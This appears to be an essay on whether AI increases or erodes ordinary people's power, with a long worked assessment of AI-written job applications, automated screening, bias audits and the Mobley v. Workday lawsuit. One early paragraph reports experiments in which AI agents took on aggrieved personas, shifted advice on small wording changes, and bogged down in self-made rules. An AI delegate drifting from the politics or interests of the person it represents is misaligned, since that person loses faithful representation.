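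This would help with the collective action problem that kept the bank's customers waiting for one another. But a coalition also needs something to bargain with. The factory has to pay the residents only if they can stop it, through a legal right or some other means, and AI doesn't give them that power. Krier acknowledges a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. *The Algorithmic Hand* makes the more modest claim that AI can't create a commitment to democracy where there is none, but might make it easier for citizens to act together and harder for institutions to ignore them.

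Hall's own experiments show that the tools still need much improvement. Agents that did repetitive, grinding work were more likely to adopt the persona of aggrieved Marxists, which would be a problem in a delegate meant to represent someone else's politics. An AI system that recommended how to vote on shareholder proposals often changed its advice after small changes in wording. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done. He also asks what an agent would do if its user told it to lodge a complaint against the company that built its model.

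The best real case so far is probably Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025. Citizens describe problems to its chatbot, which drafts proposals that the party's lawmakers may take up. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7 per cent of the vote. But many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men, and it takes no position on divisive issues. Respondents to the Seoul poll agreed most widely with the statement that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives.

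### What would count as evidence

A quiet decade of rising incomes wouldn't show whether people were keeping or losing control. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's lives to improve for a while as their influence shrinks, and Jedlička allows for a long calm before any revolt. The number of protests is a poor guide too, because people may protest more when they are losing. Who wins when interests conflict is a better guide, especially where AI has already replaced much of the labour.

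Kulveit and colleagues' account would gain support if strikes over AI failed more often in industries where AI could do the strikers' work, or if governments that came to rely less on taxes from wages could make unpopular decisions without losing office. It would also gain support if countries stopped requiring human review of automated decisions after losing business to countries that didn't require it, because that would show economic pressure weakening people's control over the state.

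Jedlička's account would be more convincing if organised groups got profitable systems withdrawn years after their introduction, and the systems stayed withdrawn. Poland's decision to stop profiling unemployed people is an encouraging example, but the program was simple and the state could easily do without it. Lasting differences between countries would also support his account, if the more protective countries did not fall far behind.

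The best test of Hall and Krier's view would be a campaign in which citizens used AI to win something that cost a powerful opponent money. More letters to the council wouldn't be enough, since the council may have software to read them. If only a few dozen owners and officials could still redirect the most important AI systems, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would be right that humans had kept control, but the workshop owner would still have no say over her business rates.

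## A worked assessment: job applicants and automated hiring

The workshop owner's son is looking for work, and a friend tells him that AI has given applicants like him more power. Hiring suits a full assessment because researchers can count applications and jobs, and a long court case has shown what applicants can do about a rejection.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and employers have 200 vacancies, each for one person.

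| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications each person sends | 10 | 100 |
| Applications each vacancy receives | 50 | 500 |
| Time to read them, at 5 minutes each | About 4 hours | About 42 hours |
| Largest share of people who can get a job | 20% | 20% |

Few employers will spend a working week reading applications for one vacancy, so suppose they all buy software that picks 50 for a person to read. Everyone can now apply for ten times as many jobs, but the same number of people get hired, and software makes the first decision on each application.

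Nobody gains by sending fewer applications. If employers chose at random and everyone sent 10, the son could expect 0.2 offers. If he alone sent 100, he could expect about 2. If everyone sent 100, he would be back to 0.2, and if he alone then returned to 10, he could expect 0.02.

The software forwards one in ten of his applications, so a person still reads about ten of them. But the software's screening now determines which ten employers read about him, a choice he used to make himself.

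### The claim and the outcome

Sellers of job application tools mostly promise a high volume of applications. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that a tool costing about $20 can apply for jobs on his platform automatically. *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* (2026) describes services that send tailored applications while their customers sleep.

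These tools submit applications, but the son wants a job. A testable version of his friend's claim is that within six months, with help from a tool's supplier, he can get a job he would accept while other applicants use similar tools. Those applicants are affected too, so the assessment needs separate verdicts for him and for applicants as a group, as well as for employers and the vendors that sell them screening software.

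### Choosing a baseline

Real increases are smaller than the tenfold one in the illustration. Axios (2026) reported that the recruiting firm Ashby counted about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* cites Greenhouse data showing that the average candidate sends 239 per cent more applications than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or about 3.4 times as many. If applications in the illustration had only tripled, reading them would be tedious but possible, at 12.5 hours per vacancy.

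Both companies sell software for handling applications, and their averages can mislead. Greenhouse counted 2,539 applicants for every 10 jobs, but Chait said most were chasing the same famous companies. In *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, Royle (2026) reported his advice not to apply only to OpenAI. A joinery firm near the workshop might get a dozen applicants. Vacancies also attract more applicants when employers are hiring less, whether or not anyone uses AI, so a comparison with 2021 can't isolate AI's effect.

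Employers were already using screening software when applicants began writing applications with AI. Derek Mobley, an American who had lost his IT job around 2017, sued the maker of one such program in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, and blamed the software for more than 100 rejections. A flood of AI-written applications may have led employers to rely on such software more.

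### What happened on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. The table compares jobs posted before and after ChatGPT's release.

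| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | About 12 | About 17 |
| Chance that an application won the job (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a job went to anyone (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Share of applications from people with no previous job on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |

As in the illustration, applications rose sharply but hiring did not. Employers considered more applications per job than before, but a smaller share of the total. Much of the increase came from extra applicants, as the number of workers applying rose by 46 per cent while the average number of applications each sent rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. AI may have encouraged newcomers by making applications easier to write, or the site may have attracted them for other reasons. In both periods an algorithm ranked applications, mainly by workers'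 reputation and past performance, so software already influenced whom employers noticed.

Galdin and Silbert mainly studied what employers could learn about applicants from their written applications. They used a language model to score the applications, giving the most weight to how closely each one engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application usually scored higher. Among those hired, people who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers read the letters without knowing how long applicants had spent on them, and a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant about as much as cutting her price by $26.

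In the later data, the same improvement in a letter was worth only about $15, and letter scores no longer predicted good ratings. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average, so careful applicants had lost a way to stand out.

To estimate how this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications gave no information about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent, while employers were about as well off as before, because the lower wages roughly offset the loss from hiring less able workers. The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, since real employers still gave the letters some weight. It also covers small coding jobs, for which employers have little other information about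 applicants.

### People whose writing held them back

AI can also make hiring fairer. A good carpenter may write badly, and an employer who judges him by his letter will overlook him. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton tested the effect of writing help in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour market. Jobseekers randomly assigned help with spelling, grammar and phrasing found work about 8 per cent more often, and the researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. The software was an older kind that left people to describe their own experience, which may be why it didn't make the résumés less informative.

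*Labor market signals* (2026) is less encouraging about newer tools. In two field experiments, language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more highly.

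An applicant can still gain from AI while cover letters become less useful. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that Freelancer.com workers with access to an AI cover-letter tool got more replies from employers. Over the same period, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by about half, and employers turned to workers' past jobs instead. That shift would hurt the newcomers whom AI had helped to apply.

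Economists disagree about whether AI must make applications less informative. In empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences in skill harder to see under some conditions and easier to see under others. If the best joiners also get the most out of AI, their letters could stand out more than before.

### What applicants lost when software made the first cut

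Applicants never had much shared control over hiring, since employers set the criteria and most give no reasons for a rejection. But with automated hiring, they can lose the chance to be judged by someone who could notice that an unusual career made sense. Axios reports that only 21 per cent of recruiters in a survey were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. About 63 per cent of American applicants had been through an interview with AI, and 38 per cent said they had abandoned an application because it included one.

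Employers can save people time later by being more selective at the start. According to Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications*, Ashby found that applicants were half as likely to get a first interview as five years earlier, but those who got one were more likely to receive an offer than in 2021. These figures don't show whether the right people got the interviews.

Audits give some reason for concern. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan attached different names to the same résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests. Because only the names changed, this is good evidence about those models, but the researchers did not test commercial screening products, whose makers may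 remove names first.

Human recruiters are biased too, and software can be fairer if its designers aim for that. *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, compared ways of screening applicants to a large American company. An algorithm that simply learned from past hiring picked stronger candidates than the recruiters did, but fewer Black and Hispanic ones. Another version, which gave extra credit to types of candidates the company knew less about, picked stronger candidates than the recruiters did and more Black and Hispanic ones. The researchers estimated these results from past applications, so an employer would still have to check that they hold in actual use.

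### One gatekeeper or many

The son depends little on the firm that supplies his application tool, because many others sell something similar. He could be much more exposed to a screening vendor he has never dealt with. Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 30 per cent of suitable applicants. If ten employers used unrelated systems with that error rate, about 6 in a million suitable applicants would be rejected by all ten, compared with 300,000 in a million if all ten relied on the same score.

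A central dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether applicants face something like a single system. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says its screening tools discriminated against him and others like him. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that he and his fellow plaintiffs accuse Workday of applying common screening logic across its customers. They rely on *disparate impact*, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

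Workday denies this. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If Workday is right, the same error is less likely to affect an applicant at several employers, but the applicant may have to challenge each employer separately. If the plaintiffs are right, applicants are more exposed to one company and have a better case for suing it together.

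The statistics so far don't settle the matter. The plaintiffs' expert reported that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but this figure doesn't measure the size of the difference, because it also depends on the number of applicants. If two groups had 500,000 applicants each and about a fifth of them passed, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would produce 18 standard deviations. With 5,000 in each group, the gap would have to be about 14 points. Workday also says that the expert had no data on age and gave no opinion about what caused the disparities.

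Workday's comparison is also weak. Workday says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have probably been rejected often by both groups of employers. A better test would compare similar applications to the same employer with the feature on and off.

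### Who makes the decision

An employer can delegate screening and still get the applicants it would have chosen, just as the author in Sen's example gets the commas he wants. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. Mobley recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* that he began to suspect otherwise when a rejection arrived at that hour one weekend.

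The hour of the email suggests that software sent it, but a recruiter could have made the decision earlier, or a simple rule could have rejected everyone without a certain licence. Conversely, a recruiter can have the final say but never open the applications at the bottom of a ranking. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, the judge, Rita Lin, said that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire.

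An employer could check its control over its hiring software by having someone read 50 randomly chosen applications that the software had rejected. At five minutes each, this would take about four hours. The employer would have good reason to think it was getting what it wanted if the reader found nobody worth interviewing, but not if she found ten people who were.

### Challenging a rejection

The first obstacle for an applicant is finding out whether the employer used hiring software. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that lawsuits over such software are still rare, and that experts think many applicants may not know employers use it. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases which show that the question can go unanswered even in court, because an employer can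 defeat a discrimination claim without a ruling on whether it used AI.

Cost is the next obstacle. Mobley's fellow applicants told the court in September 2026 that the case was too expensive and complex for individual suits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Lin had provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim together in May 2025, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants in a class action. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) notes that members of the group could still sue individually if she broke it up. In Morriss's terms, they would keep the ability to sue, but most would probably lack the ableness. Lin will hold a hearing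 on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anybody.

Applicants can now expect less help from the US government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not stop private suits such as Mobley's.

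Some states and cities have taken the opposite approach. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city was enforcing the law poorly. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

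The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Employers who use it will have to tell applicants and assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. The bank's reviewer in the workshop owner's case lacked that authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that software makes alone, though an employer can argue that the right doesn't apply if a recruiter approves each rejection.

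### Four verdicts

The son has gained the power to produce applications, but probably only a small or temporary power to get a job. He gains most if he writes badly, works well and starts using AI before his rivals do. If a careful letter used to be his main advantage, he may be worse off. This assumes that the number of jobs stays roughly fixed. If AI helped employers fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty, many applicants could gain at once. There is no sign of that on Freelancer.com, where hiring fell slightly, though the site may not be typical.

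Applicants as a group have probably lost a little power so far. They do more work for about the same number of jobs, and they are more exposed to decisions that they can't see or easily contest. Their loss of shared control is small because they had so little. The premise most open to doubt is that software screens people worse than busy recruiters do. If independent audits of the products employers actually use showed fewer wrongful rejections and less discrimination, the group could gain overall. A right to have rejections reviewed by someone with the authority to reverse them would also help. If applicants need some minimum power to correct errors, sending more applications can't make up for lacking it.

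Employers have kept or increased their power over applicants, because they can choose among more people and replace each applicant more easily. They have less power to find the best person if cover letters are less informative, though Galdin and Silbert's simulation suggests that lower wages may roughly compensate for this. This assessment assumes that employers can still see and correct what their software does. If an employer's staff could not explain the software's rankings or find good candidates without them, the employer would have given up control over its hiring and become dependent on the vendor.

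Screening vendors have gained influence over who gets considered, but it is hard to say how much. A vendor that could deliberately change its scores has some social power over whom employers interview. Workday says that most customers never used one of the three disputed features, and only about 18 per cent of the employers in its comparison had switched any of them on. If that is typical and recruiters look well beyond the top of the list, Workday's power over applicants is modest. But if many employers used the same scores and rarely read low-scoring applications, a few vendors would have more power over the son's search for work than any single employer does.
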